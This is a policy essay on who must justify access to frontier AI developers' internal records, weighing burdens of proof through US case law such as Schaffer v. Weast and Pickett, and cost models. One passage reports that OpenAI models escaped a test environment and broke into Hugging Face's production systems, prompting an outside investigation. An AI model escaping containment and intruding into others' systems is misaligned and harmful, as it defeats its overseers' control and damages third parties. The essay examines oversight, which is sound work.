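# Who Must Justify Access to a Frontier AI Developer's Internal Records: Burdens of Proof and Access Rules for Regulators and Auditors

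## What is requested, and what a burden of proof decides

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the state of the art, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines "near" as no more than a year behind the best models. These companies publish reports on their models, called model cards or system cards, but keep much more in unpublished internal records, such as logs of training runs, transcripts of safety tests and managers' memos approving releases. Regulators, auditors and opponents in court increasingly ask for these records. Developers often resist, citing trade secrets, security, users' privacy or the cost of retrieving the records.

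A burden of proof determines who loses a dispute over access when the facts remain unclear. The facts often do remain unclear, because the developer has the records and the requester can only guess at their contents. Published reports are of limited help because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

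### The records

Training records describe how a model was made. The data mixture lists the sources the model learned from and the share of each. It can expose pirated books, or test questions that leaked into the training data and inflated later scores. Companies treat the mixture as a competitive secret. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright suit over the Llama models, Meta gave that reason for withholding Llama 2's mixture (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026, *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*). Run logs record each training run's dates, settings and computing power. If the logs show more computing power than a company declared, the company may have left out a run.

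A checkpoint is a snapshot of a model's parameters saved during training. An examiner can run a series of checkpoints to find when a dangerous ability appeared and to investigate whether safety training removed it or only taught the model to refuse. But a checkpoint is also a working model, so anyone who copies it has the model. The reward specification, by contrast, is an ordinary document or piece of code that sets out which outputs earned a higher score during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from graded attempts. It can reveal that the company rewarded the model for passing the same kind of test that the company later cited as evidence of safety.

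Evaluation records describe how the company tested the model. A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or making a pathogen. The public usually sees only a score. The full transcripts of what testers asked and what the model did show whether a low score came from inability, refusal, a broken tool or a grader's mistake. Elicitation settings are the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget testers used to try to draw out the ability, and models tend to score lower when these are limited.

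An accurate score can still mislead. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, describes developers who report only results from models with safeguards on. These results make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone got around the safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that neither results from before safeguards are applied nor results from after give a complete picture alone.

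Unreported test runs are hard to request, because an outsider cannot name a run it has never heard of. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting template, has developers state whether they ran a test on earlier versions of the model without reporting it, and how they handle the "file-drawer" risk that unwelcome results stay unpublished. Brundage and colleagues use the term "completeness problem" for the general difficulty of confirming that every relevant system, training run and decision process has been identified. Gaps in a report are weak evidence of concealment, though. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) found considerable variation in what developers report. They suggested that developers left some of the common gaps either because the item had not occurred to them or because a practical constraint, such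 as worry about revealing security-relevant details, discouraged them from including it.

Governance records show what people in the company knew and decided. A release memo names who approved a model, on what evidence and over whose objections. An incident report describes what went wrong and how long it took anyone to notice. Brundage and colleagues also list board minutes, approval emails, request tickets and the message threads in which staff escalated a concern. Such records connect a test result to a decision, which transcripts cannot do. They also stay useful for longer. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, rate audits of governance as the slowest to become outdated and audits of a model's behaviour as the quickest, because new attacks and new architectures keep arriving. But a tidy approval process reveals little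 about whether the model is dangerous.

One kind of record seldom settles a question. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators received transcripts, had to ask how OpenAI had assembled the datasets, and requested a fuller set. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data, so they could study what the models had written but could not independently rerun the behaviour.

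### Who asks, and by what right

METR and Redwood were at OpenAI because OpenAI agreed to let them in. Most outside access to a developer's internal records still depends on such agreement, and if the developer declines a request, an evaluator can do little beyond saying so publicly or invoking its contract. Burdens of proof matter once a requester has a legal right to ask, and regulators, auditors and litigants each get that right from a different source.

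A regulator's right to a developer's records comes from a statute, and the statute's wording determines how far it extends. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission request documents from developers of general-purpose models. Other laws require only scheduled reports. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The developer writes the summary, and the duty to send it does not by itself entitle the agency to the underlying test logs.

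A mandated auditor is a private firm that the law obliges the developer to hire and admit, so the auditor's right of access comes from the developer's duty. Illinois created the first such role in the United States with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026. California and New York already required transparency and reporting, but neither required a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois requirement starts on January 1, 2028, and applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The audit tests compliance with the Act, so the auditor's claim is strongest for records that bear on a duty in the Act. The auditor cannot punish a refusal, since only the state's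 Attorney General can enforce the law.

A litigant's right to see a developer's records comes from the lawsuit. Discovery is the pretrial procedure by which one party obtains evidence from another, and in US federal courts it reaches material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. Cen and colleagues explain proportionality as whether the burden of producing the evidence suits those needs. An author suing over copyright can seek the data mixture, but would struggle to justify a request for tests of the model's ability to synthesise nerve agents. Unlike an agency with a general power to inspect, a litigant also needs a claim that survives long enough to reach discovery.

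### Burdens, standards and presumptions

Lawyers use "burden of proof" to mean two things, which Justice O'Connor distinguished in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), writing for the US Supreme Court. The burden of production is the duty to present evidence on a point. The burden of persuasion determines which party loses if the evidence is closely balanced.

A party that fails to meet its burden of production loses before anyone weighs the evidence. In a US trial, this usually results in a dismissal or a directed verdict, according to FindLaw's *Burden of Production*. The burden can shift back and forth as each side answers the other.

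The burden of persuasion normally stays with the same party throughout a case, and *Schaffer* shows its effect unusually clearly. The parents of a boy with learning disabilities argued that a Maryland school district had offered him an inadequate education plan, and sought repayment of his private-school fees. The administrative judge found the evidence close, placed the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. A federal court then held that the district bore the burden. The same judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence in "equipoise", and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court eventually put the burden back on the parents, because its default where a statute is silent is to place the burden on the side seeking relief.

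A legislature or agency can choose another tie-breaker. The US Department of Labor once applied a "true doubt" rule to certain benefits claims, including those of miners with black lung disease, so that the claimant won when the evidence was evenly balanced. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994) because it conflicted with the Administrative Procedure Act, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an order unless another statute provides otherwise.

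The standard of proof, which is set separately, is how convinced the decision-maker has to be. In US civil cases the default is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. The Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025) lists the main grounds for requiring a higher standard, such as "clear and convincing" evidence. A statute or the Constitution may require it, or the government may be taking an unusually coercive step against a person, such as stripping them of citizenship. In that case, which concerned overtime pay, a trial court had ruled against an employer for failing to prove an exemption by clear and convincing evidence, and the Supreme Court sent the case back because the lower standard applied.

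When a party proves one fact, a presumption treats a second fact as true unless the opponent produces evidence against it. Under the federal *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, a presumption in an ordinary civil case shifts only this burden of producing evidence, and the burden of persuasion stays with the party who had it at the start. A statute can give a presumption more force, so its drafters have to specify which burden the presumption shifts.

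### One request under four rules

Suppose a developer publishes only one result from a test of biological-weapons skills, in which its new model solved 20% of the tasks. The developer's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards at 30%. A regulator asks for every run of the test, not knowing that the developer ran it nine times. In one run, a checkpoint from before safety training scored 41% with extra attempts per task.

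The regulator has the published report and nothing else. The report omits the number of runs. Whether the regulator ever sees the 41% depends on the rule:

| Rule on access | Regulator points to the report; developer offers nothing | Both sides offer evidence and it balances evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator must prove that unreported runs exist and matter | Request fails | Request fails |
| As above, but the law presumes both points if the report omits the number of runs | Request succeeds | Request fails |
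| Developer must prove that no unreported run matters | Request succeeds | Request succeeds |
| Standing access: the regulator needs no reason | Request succeeds | Request succeeds |

The records are the same in every row. In the first row, the developer wins by staying silent, and it gains more from silence the worse its unpublished results are. The presumption in the second row removes that advantage, and an honest developer can easily answer it with a run log. Once a developer gives a credible answer, the regulator again bears the burden of persuasion.

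The higher a drafter sets the standard of proof, the more often the result depends on who bears the burden of persuasion. Let *p* be the decision-maker's probability that the unreported runs matter, and let *t* be the level of confidence the standard demands. If the regulator bears the burden, it wins when *p* is greater than *t*. If the developer bears it, the developer must show with confidence above *t* that the runs don't matter, so the regulator wins whenever *p* is at least 1 − *t*. The two rules give different results only when *p* is from 1 − *t* to *t*. With *t* at 50%, that happens only when *p* is exactly 50%, which fits O'Connor's remark that very few cases end in equipoise. With *t* at 75%, a rough stand-in for clear and convincing evidence, it happens for every *p* from 25% to 75%.

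The arithmetic assumes that the decision-maker has evidence to weigh. In a dispute over records there is often none, because only the records themselves show what they contain. The outcome then depends on who bears the burden of production. For access requests, that burden probably matters more than the burden of persuasion, which gets most of the attention.

### Justifying a request and proving a violation

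Whether the regulator may see the nine runs is a separate question from whether the developer broke a rule, but people on both sides confuse the two. A developer may object to a request on the grounds that nobody has shown any wrongdoing, which would require the regulator to finish its inquiry before starting it. A regulator may treat a startling record as if it were a finding that the developer broke a rule.

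Even after the regulator obtains the 41% run, it must still identify a duty that the company breached. If the law forbids misleading statements about risk, the regulator has to show that leaving the run out misled readers. The company may reply that its policy covers only the version it released, that the extra attempts made the score incomparable with the 30% line, or that a scoring bug inflated the result. Some of these replies may be valid. The transcripts and settings would help to test them, which is a reason to grant access but not to presume guilt.

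In discovery, a litigant can get documents by showing relevance and proportionality, without first proving the claim. *Schaffer* went further and relied on access to records in deciding who had to prove the claim. The parents argued that the school district should carry the burden because it knew more. O'Connor called this their most plausible argument but rejected it, largely because the statute already let parents review all the school's records on their child and obtain an independent evaluation. A developer that cites *Schaffer* to resist a request for records therefore misreads it, because the parents' access was part of the reason for leaving the burden of proof on them.

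The employees in *E.M.D. Sales* also relied on their employer's control of the evidence, this time to argue for a stricter standard of proof, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument. That decision too concerns who wins the case and does not decide how much anyone must show to obtain a document.

The consequences of a mistake also differ. Producing test logs unnecessarily takes up staff time and carries some risk of a leak, while a mistaken finding of violation brings a penalty and a public accusation. This supports requiring less justification for a records request than for a finding of violation, though the requirement need not be the same for every record. A leaked checkpoint cannot be recalled, so a legislature might sensibly require a fuller justification for a checkpoint than for a run log. It could still make some violations very easy to prove, such as failure to file a report on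 time, where the regulator would only need to show that no report had arrived by the deadline.

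## Deciding who should carry the burden

Most arguments for placing the burden of proof on the requester assume that whoever wants the law to change something should explain why. A request for records would make a company do something it would not otherwise do, so the company need not comply unless the requester gives a reason.

US courts put the burden of proof on plaintiffs for most issues. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, suggest that they do so because people mostly obey the law and because discovery gives both sides roughly similar costs of proof. When those conditions fail, courts often move the burden. In the US tax court, for example, the tax authority brings the claim, but the taxpayer has to disprove it because they have the financial records. This default is therefore a weak guide to disputes over files that only one side has seen.

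A second argument is that a search takes up staff time and risks a leak even if it finds nothing. This is a good argument for requiring a reason but not for requiring proof, because a requester can state a purpose and keep to it without knowing what the files contain.

Requesters who face no limits may also make broad requests in the hope of finding something useful. In the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against Microsoft and OpenAI, OpenAI complained of nearly 500 million requests for admission, which are statements that the other side must admit or deny. Regulators can overreach too. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) expect that if laws apply only above a set amount of training compute, some companies will aim to stay just below it and regulators will respond by auditing training practices, at substantial cost and with no matching gain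 in safety.

But a limit on scope can prevent fishing expeditions without making anyone prove a case in advance, and the proportionality rule in federal discovery already sets one. Requests are also broad partly because people who cannot see what records exist tend to ask for everything. OpenAI at first declined to search its own training data, so the newspapers had to look for their articles in a computing environment that OpenAI controlled.

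A better argument for placing the burden on the requester is that a company that expects to hand over every unflattering test result may stop looking for problems. Cen and colleagues describe two cases that make this plausible. Job applicants suing Workday, which sells software for screening candidates, asked for its data on bias. Workday replied that its tool was "an algorithm, not a model" and that no evaluation data existed. The applicants pointed to a company fact sheet that described statistical tests for bias, but the court accepted Workday's answer without further inquiry. In Idaho, disabled people challenged a tool that set their Medicaid budgets. The state agency had never tested the tool for accuracy or bias, and its lawyers had advised it to halt any testing during the lawsuit.

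Both cases show that litigation can discourage testing, but placing the burden on the requester would not necessarily help. Workday benefited because the supposed absence of tests ended the inquiry. If Workday had needed to justify its answer, it would have had to explain the missing data and the fact sheet. A legal duty to run particular tests would more directly counter the incentive to avoid testing.

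### Why the developer might have to justify a refusal

The developer can usually answer a question about its records with less time and money than an outsider would need. One of its engineers may be able to export a list of test runs in an afternoon. An outsider would have to rebuild the test and pay for the computing, and would still learn only how the released model behaves.

This holds for a run log but not for every record. The developer also estimates its own costs. In litigation over MiDAS, a Michigan system that automatically accused people of unemployment fraud, the state's technology department said compliance could cost more than $1 million. The unemployment agency estimated $1.5 million just to review contractors' emails for privilege. The agency also proposed to produce claimants' records by opening them screen by screen, printing each page and scanning the printout. Lawyers for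 the contractors who had built the system argued that a single database query would do. The judge would not settle that question without hearing from both sides' technical staff, but held that whoever controls the data must take the lead in proposing whose files to search and which search terms to use.

The developer is also the only party that can know what records exist. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta's designated witness testified that the company could not find evidence of what it had downloaded from a library of pirated books. A former employee's download logs surfaced in April 2025. Meta had also never searched two internal catalogues that showed approvals for acquiring such data, and the plaintiffs' lawyers learned of the catalogues only through a link in a document Meta had handed over.

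The episode can also support the opposite conclusion. A large company may not know what its own employees have stored, and it is hard to prove that no further records exist. Even an honest developer could fail to prove this, so it is fairer to require proof of a diligent search.

The last argument for placing the burden on the developer is that wrongly refusing a request may harm the public more than wrongly granting one. Michigan's auditor general reviewed more than 22,000 MiDAS fraud determinations and found no fraud in 93% of them. No claimant could have discovered that error rate from a single file. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that much of the value of regulating frontier AI lies in gathering evidence before dangerous properties clearly emerge, which a regulator can't do if it must first demonstrate the danger.

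A developer can reply that most refused requests would have turned up nothing important, and that some wrongly granted requests also harm the public. A leaked transcript with working instructions for a pathogen, for example, would hurt people beyond the developer's shareholders. Whether wrongly refusing access does more harm than wrongly granting it therefore depends on the record requested.

### The circular demand

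A requester that bears the burden of proof may need the records to show that it should have them. In the earlier example, a regulator asked for records of every run of a biological-weapons test, unaware that the developer had run it nine times. If the developer insists that the regulator first show that unreported runs exist, the best proof is the list of runs, which is part of what the regulator asked for.

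Cen and colleagues call this situation the "privatization of proof". They define it as private parties' control over evidence when those parties can demand a justification for access while withholding the information needed to give one. It arises when a developer objects both that the requester hasn't shown a need for the material and that trade secrecy or some other protection shields it regardless of need. To answer the first objection, the requester needs information that the developer withholds under the second.

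The problem is older than AI. Cen and colleagues cite the legal scholar Alexander Reinert, who argued that modern US pleading rules require plaintiffs to state specific facts before discovery even when only the defendant's files contain them. They argue that AI makes matters worse because of seven things that developers tend to have and requesters lack:

- the model, including its parameters and the ability to query it;
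- the data used to train and test it;
- documentation of design decisions;
- logs of how people use the system and how it behaves;
- expertise;
- computing power;
- infrastructure, such as the software tools for running and analysing the system.

A requester who obtains one item may be unable to use it without others, although arguments about access usually concern the model and the data. Teachers in Houston challenged a proprietary system that scored them on their students' test results. Their expert saw part of the source code under a protective order but still could not reproduce the scores, because each score depended on data about other teachers and their students. Requesters need expertise even to word the request, because someone who has never heard of elicitation settings won't ask for them.

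Cen and colleagues drew their cases from their own knowledge, a casebook, news reports and citation searches, so we can't tell from them how often the circle defeats a good claim. But for one product, they surveyed every proceeding they could find in which the parties fought over source code.

### The TrueAllele cases

The program TrueAllele analyses mixed DNA samples and estimates how strongly the evidence points to a particular person. Its maker, Cybergenetics, treats the source code as a trade secret. Criminal defendants have asked for the code to check whether the program works as claimed. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings with a dispute over access to the code, and courts declined to compel disclosure in 21.

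The legal test for scientific evidence made little difference to whether courts granted access. Some US courts use the *Frye* test and consider whether the relevant scientists generally accept a method. Others use *Daubert* and also consider whether the method can be tested and how often it errs, which might seem to favour inspection. Courts refused 12 of 13 requests under *Frye*. State courts refused all three under *Daubert*, though the one federal court in the survey granted access.

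*People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015) shows how hard the requester's burden can be to meet. A California appeals court overturned an order to disclose the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program, because the defence had not shown a specific enough need for it. A defence declaration showed a good understanding of TrueAllele's methods, and the court counted this against the request, reasoning that someone who understood the methods had less need of the code. Yet a defence that understood less would presumably have struggled to show a specific need. The court also relied on published validation studies of the program, although its developer, Dr. Perlin, had produced much of that evidence and had a financial interest in the product.

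A New Jersey appeals court reached the opposite conclusion in *State v. Pickett* (2021). It found that Cybergenetics or law enforcement had conducted 35 of 36 validation studies and that Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed papers. The version of TrueAllele used in the case was also newer than every study the prosecution cited. A description of a method can't show whether programmers implemented it correctly, so the court ordered disclosure. It addressed the company's commercial interest with a protective order, which it said would safeguard both the company's intellectual property and the defendant's liberty.

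Pickett's lawyers could also point to errors in similar software. The opinion, which Justia reproduces, describes a 2017 review that found FST, a DNA program from New York City's medical examiner, unreliable. It also describes coding errors that analysts found in STRmix, a TrueAllele competitor, after its maker had to reveal the code. But FST's code was available only because a federal judge had ordered its release in another case. Cen and colleagues report that specific arguments about errors in comparable software featured in all three cases where defendants won. Those defendants could justify access partly because someone else had already obtained access to similar software.

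Prosecutors disputed the court's account of these errors. In a motion for reconsideration that Cybergenetics summarises on its website, they argued that testing, not source-code review, had uncovered the problems in FST and STRmix. STRmix (2021) also complained that some briefs supporting Pickett contained incorrect information about its program. Both companies have an interest in the question. If the prosecutors are right, the case for releasing source code is weaker, but a defendant would still need enough access to run independent tests.

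The figure of 21 refusals overstates how many courts examined the question independently. According to Criminal Legal News, the *Pickett* court counted 18 earlier refusals and described them as a "house of cards" because later courts had relied heavily on a 2012 Pennsylvania decision without further scrutiny. The survey also covers only one product in criminal cases, and it does not show that TrueAllele's code contains errors. But it shows that placing the burden on the requester can defeat nearly every request for years, whether or not the code is sound.

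### What each allocation costs

Cen and colleagues offer judges a three-part test for breaking the circle in individual disputes. A legislature can also break it in advance by choosing who bears the burden. Hay and Spier provide a way to compare the costs of each choice, though they use "burden of proof" to mean the burden of production.

In their model, a party without the burden of proof never presents evidence, because it wins anyway if the evidence favours it, and presenting unfavourable evidence can't help. A party with the burden presents evidence only when the evidence supports its case, since it would otherwise pay to present it and still lose. The burden therefore costs money only when the party carrying it, whether plaintiff or defendant, is right.

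The same reasoning applies to requests for records. Let *q* be the share of requests that are justified. Let C_r be the requester's cost of proving that a justified request is justified, and C_d the developer's cost of proving that an unjustified request is unjustified. The average cost per request is then *q* × C_r if the requester bears the burden and (1 − *q*) × C_d if the developer does. The requester should bear it only if

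*q* × C_r < (1 − *q*) × C_d, which is the same as *q* < C_d / (C_r + C_d).

Suppose the requester would have to spend $400,000 on experts and computing to prove its point without the developer's records, while the developer could answer from its own files for $50,000. The requester should then bear the burden only if fewer than about 11% of requests (50,000 / 450,000) are justified.

| Share of requests that are justified | Average cost if the requester bears the burden | Average cost if the developer bears the burden |
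|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20,000 | $47,500 |
| 11% | $44,000 | $44,500 |
| 30% | $120,000 | $35,000 |
| 50% | $200,000 | $25,000 |

The dollar amounts are hypothetical, and only their ratio affects the threshold. In this example, proof costs the requester eight times as much as it costs the developer, so the developer should bear the burden unless unjustified requests outnumber justified ones by more than eight to one.

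### Where the cost rule breaks down

The rule treats *q* as fixed, but the choice of who bears the burden can change it. Hay and Spier point out that a plaintiff may bring a weak claim when the defendant bears the burden, because the defendant will pay something to avoid the expense of proving itself right. If there are four justified requests a year and requesters bear the burden, proving all four costs $1.6 million. If the burden moves to developers and 40 unjustified requests arrive because asking is now free, developers will spend $2 million answering those 40. The share of justified requests falls to 9%, and the total cost rises.

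Unjustified requests are a bigger danger with litigants than with regulators. A litigant may profit if the requests lead to a settlement, while an agency's staff have to read whatever it obtains. An agency could still send careless requests if they cost it nothing, so a drafter who puts the burden of proof on the developer needs another way to limit requests, such as capping their number or requiring payment for unjustified ones.

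A deeper problem is that there may be no cost C_r at which the regulator can prove its case. Hay and Spier assume that both sides can reach the evidence, know what it contains and can afford to present it. In a footnote, they relax this assumption and consider a case where only the defendant knows which files are useful. The plaintiff will not believe the defendant's word that a file is empty and may search it anyway, which raises the plaintiff's costs. But the plaintiff can at least get the files through discovery. The regulator asking about the nine test runs can't get proof of them, however much it spends, if the proof exists only in the developer's records.

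In that case the formula is misleading about spending. The requester spends nothing and loses, even though an infinite C_r seems to make its burden infinitely expensive. Legal costs go down, but justified requests fail. The harm from those failures is the real loss, and the model omits it because Hay and Spier assume that the party in the right can always prove its case.

Replacing C_r with H, the average loss to the public when a justified request fails, accounts for that harm. If H is $5 million and the developer can still answer an unjustified request for $50,000, the threshold drops from 11% to about 1%. The figure for H is a guess, and for many records it would be far too high. Even so, a drafter who considers only legal costs will most strongly favour putting the burden on the requester in the cases where doing so causes the most harm.

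### Errors and their side effects

Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, gives a fuller account of errors. He asks how strong evidence should be before a court acts, not who must produce it, so his results apply to access requests only by analogy. He mainly argues that the required strength of evidence should depend on the consequences of each kind of mistake. For example, a driving examiner should demand more assurance of safety before licensing someone to carry hazardous substances than before issuing an ordinary licence.

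For records, this means comparing H, the loss from refusing a justified request, with G, the loss from granting an unjustified one. If *p* is the probability that a request is justified, granting it makes sense when *p* × H is greater than (1 − *p*) × G. If a wrongful refusal is nine times as harmful as a wrongful grant, the request should be granted when *p* is above 10%. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. The threshold might be near 10% for a run log and could be above 50% for a checkpoint.

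Rules about evidence also change what people do before any dispute begins. Kaplow describes a tradeoff between deterring harmful acts and chilling harmless ones. In one of his examples, a weaker evidence requirement raises the expected penalty for a harmful act from 100 to 110. A person who would have gained 105 from an act that does 300 of harm now refrains, for a net social gain of 195. But the weaker requirement also makes mistaken penalties more likely, so some people give up harmless activities and society loses the benefits.

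For a frontier developer, the harmful act might be hiding an alarming test result, and the harmless one might be running an exploratory test that outsiders could misread. Kaplow's basic model counts only the private benefit lost when someone gives up a harmless act. A safety test also benefits people outside the company, so discouraging it could cause a larger loss than the model implies. This strengthens the argument about candid testing, though it supports protecting developers from penalties for honest but alarming results at least as much as it supports keeping those results secret.

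Easier access to records might even spare honest developers some investigations. Kaplow notes that when harmful events trigger investigations, better deterrence means fewer events and so fewer innocent people investigated. If developers hid less because regulators could check, there might likewise be fewer incidents to investigate, though nobody has measured whether this happens in AI.

In *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, Sanchirico (2008) finds that when a dispute concerns how one party behaved, placing the burden of proof on the other party has the greatest effect on behaviour. This seems to favour making a regulator prove that a developer acted unsafely, but it has less bearing on who must justify access to a test log.

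### Splitting the burden

A rule can divide the burden so that each side proves what it can. The requester must first meet a low burden of proof using facts available outside the company. If the requester does, the developer must justify any refusal.

US courts already shift the burden this way in other fields. In a discrimination suit, women who show that their employer treated them differently from similarly situated men can require the employer to offer evidence of a lawful reason for dismissing them. Under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a patient who finds that a surgeon left an instrument inside them can require the surgeon to respond without first proving carelessness. Hay and Spier explain both rules with the same calculation. The fact the plaintiff shows first is much more common when the claim is true, and the defendant can often explain what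 happened at less expense than the plaintiff.

Their formula also implies that a regulator can shift the burden with fairly weak initial evidence. Suppose the costs are again $400,000 and $50,000, and only 5% of the requests a regulator might make are justified. With no further information, the requester should bear the burden, because 5% is below the 11% threshold. If the regulator then points to a suspicious fact, such as a score that jumped between two published versions of the same report, the burden should shift if that fact is more than about 2.4 times as common among justified requests as among unjustified ones. If it is four times as common, the chance that the request is justified rises to about 17%, well above the threshold.

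The threshold for shifting the burden is low because the developer can answer at so little cost. In Hay and Spier's illustration, where the plaintiff's costs are only 50% higher than the defendant's and 10% of people break the rule, the opening fact has to be six times as common among violators as among people who comply before the burden shifts to the defendant.

Some facts will not meet even the lower bar. If most developers omit the number of test runs from their reports, the omission reveals little about any one of them. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti found that several kinds of gap in reports were common and might have innocent causes. A legislature could make the omission more informative by requiring developers to publish the number of runs, because leaving it out would then call for an explanation.

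The requester must also be able to make the showing without the records. *Pickett* is only a partial model because the New Jersey court still required the defendant to show a particular need for the code, and the history of similar programs helped him do so. A regulator examining a new kind of AI system may have no similar system to cite. The regulator should then only have to identify a legal duty, a specific question about compliance with it, and a type of record likely to contain the answer. If the regulator also had to present evidence that the system is already dangerous, it would again need the records to justify access to them.

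A drafter must then decide which burden shifts. In the discrimination example, the employer takes on only the burden of production, and the employees can try to discredit its reason. Hay and Spier similarly assume that if one side presents only part of the evidence, the other will supply the rest. A regulator that has never seen the logs can't supply missing evidence. A developer with nine test runs could meet the burden of production by handing over three reassuring ones.

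It therefore also makes sense to shift the burden of persuasion to the developer for facts that only it can know. The developer would have to convince the decision-maker that it had searched properly, that the remaining runs were irrelevant or that retrieval would cost as much as it said. The requester would keep the burden on matters it can argue from outside, mainly what the law requires and why this type of record is relevant to those requirements. Issacharoff and Miller, two legal scholars whom Cen and colleagues cite, proposed a similar rule for lawsuits, under which defendants would have to disclose key facts before asking a court to dismiss a claim for lack of them.

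The split burden still works only if the regulator can see some sign that there is a question to ask. A regulator can't point to a gap in the report on a model the developer has never announced. For records like those, even a light showing can be impossible, and the law would need to require scheduled reports or grant standing access instead.

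## How much must be shown in US law: inspections, subpoenas and discovery

In US law, how much a requester must show to get records depends mainly on which power it holds. Some inspectors have standing access, such as bank examiners, who can open a bank's books without giving a reason. An agency that issues a subpoena must have a lawful purpose and ask for records relevant to it, which is usually easy to show. A party to a lawsuit has to show more.

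### Inspection without a reason

Federal law lets examiners examine all of a national bank's affairs. It requires a full on-site examination at least every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. The examiner does not have to allege anything, and no court reviews the decision to examine. A bank accepts these terms when it takes a federal charter.

Federal law largely reserves inspection of national banks' records on demand for the banks' supervisors. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), New York's attorney general had sought lending data from several national banks to check for racial discrimination. The Supreme Court held that he could sue the banks under state law and obtain documents as any litigant would, but that this rule barred him from issuing his own subpoenas to them. Frontier developers face several enforcers but have no comparable supervisor.

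The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects most businesses from inspection on demand. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), a workplace-safety inspector tried to enter the working area of an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm; it had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner refused to let the inspector in, and the Supreme Court held that the inspector needed a warrant.

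But the Court made the warrant easy to get. The inspector only had to show a judge that the agency had chosen the firm under a general plan based on neutral criteria, and did not need evidence that the firm had broken the law. An AI agency with a similar power could get a warrant by showing that a developer's turn had come up on a published schedule.

Closely regulated industries are the exception to the warrant requirement. *New York v. Burger* (1987) concerned a Brooklyn junkyard where police officers, without a warrant, asked for the owner's licence and his record of vehicles and parts. He had neither, and the officers found stolen vehicles in the yard. The Supreme Court upheld the search and set three conditions for inspecting a closely regulated business without a warrant:

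- the government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry;
- the regulation needs warrantless inspections to work;
- the statute does the job of a warrant, by telling owners that inspections will happen and by limiting their time, place and scope.

A court applying *Burger* reviews the inspection scheme, and the government does not have to explain why it picked one junkyard over another.

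In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court read the exception narrowly. A city ordinance required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, and a hotel owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Court said it had treated only four industries as closely regulated: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running a junkyard. It declined to add hotels because nothing inherent in running one poses a clear and significant risk to public welfare. Hotels needed licences and had to meet sanitary standards, but so did many ordinary businesses. Justice Scalia, dissenting, pointed out that lower courts had applied the exception more broadly, including to nursing homes, barbershops and rabbit dealers.

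The city lost because a hotel owner could not take an objection to a neutral decision-maker without risking arrest. The remedy was modest, since an officer could hand over an administrative subpoena on the spot and a judge would become involved only if the owner objected. If the officer reasonably suspected tampering, he could guard the register until the hearing.

### Whether frontier AI development is closely regulated

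Regulators almost certainly cannot inspect a frontier developer without a warrant today, because *Burger* requires a statute authorising such inspections and no US statute does. It is harder to say whether courts would uphold such a statute if a legislature passed one.

AI developers look more like mine operators than hoteliers in the risks they pose. In SB 53, California's legislature expressed concern that advanced AI could enable biological attacks and escape human control, and the Hugging Face break-in makes that concern harder to dismiss. It also need not matter that the industry is new. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the mining case, the Supreme Court refused to treat how long an industry had been regulated as decisive, because a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could then never qualify for warrantless inspection.

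The weak point is that there is little regulation. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report. New York's RAISE Act is somewhat closer to a licensing scheme. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the Act, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the oversight office's costs. It must renew the statement every two years. But the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts. The Brooklyn junkyard's owner, by contrast, had to keep a record of his stock for the police to inspect.

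A broader statute could change this. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI developers as companies, as US law does with banks and insurers, instead of regulating individual models. The law might apply to developers whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds a set amount. It could then cover activities that have little to do with any one model, such as how a company guards its algorithmic secrets or watches for sabotage by insiders. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on which duties to impose and do not argue for warrantless searches. Still, such a law would give a court much more regulation to cite than SB 53 does.

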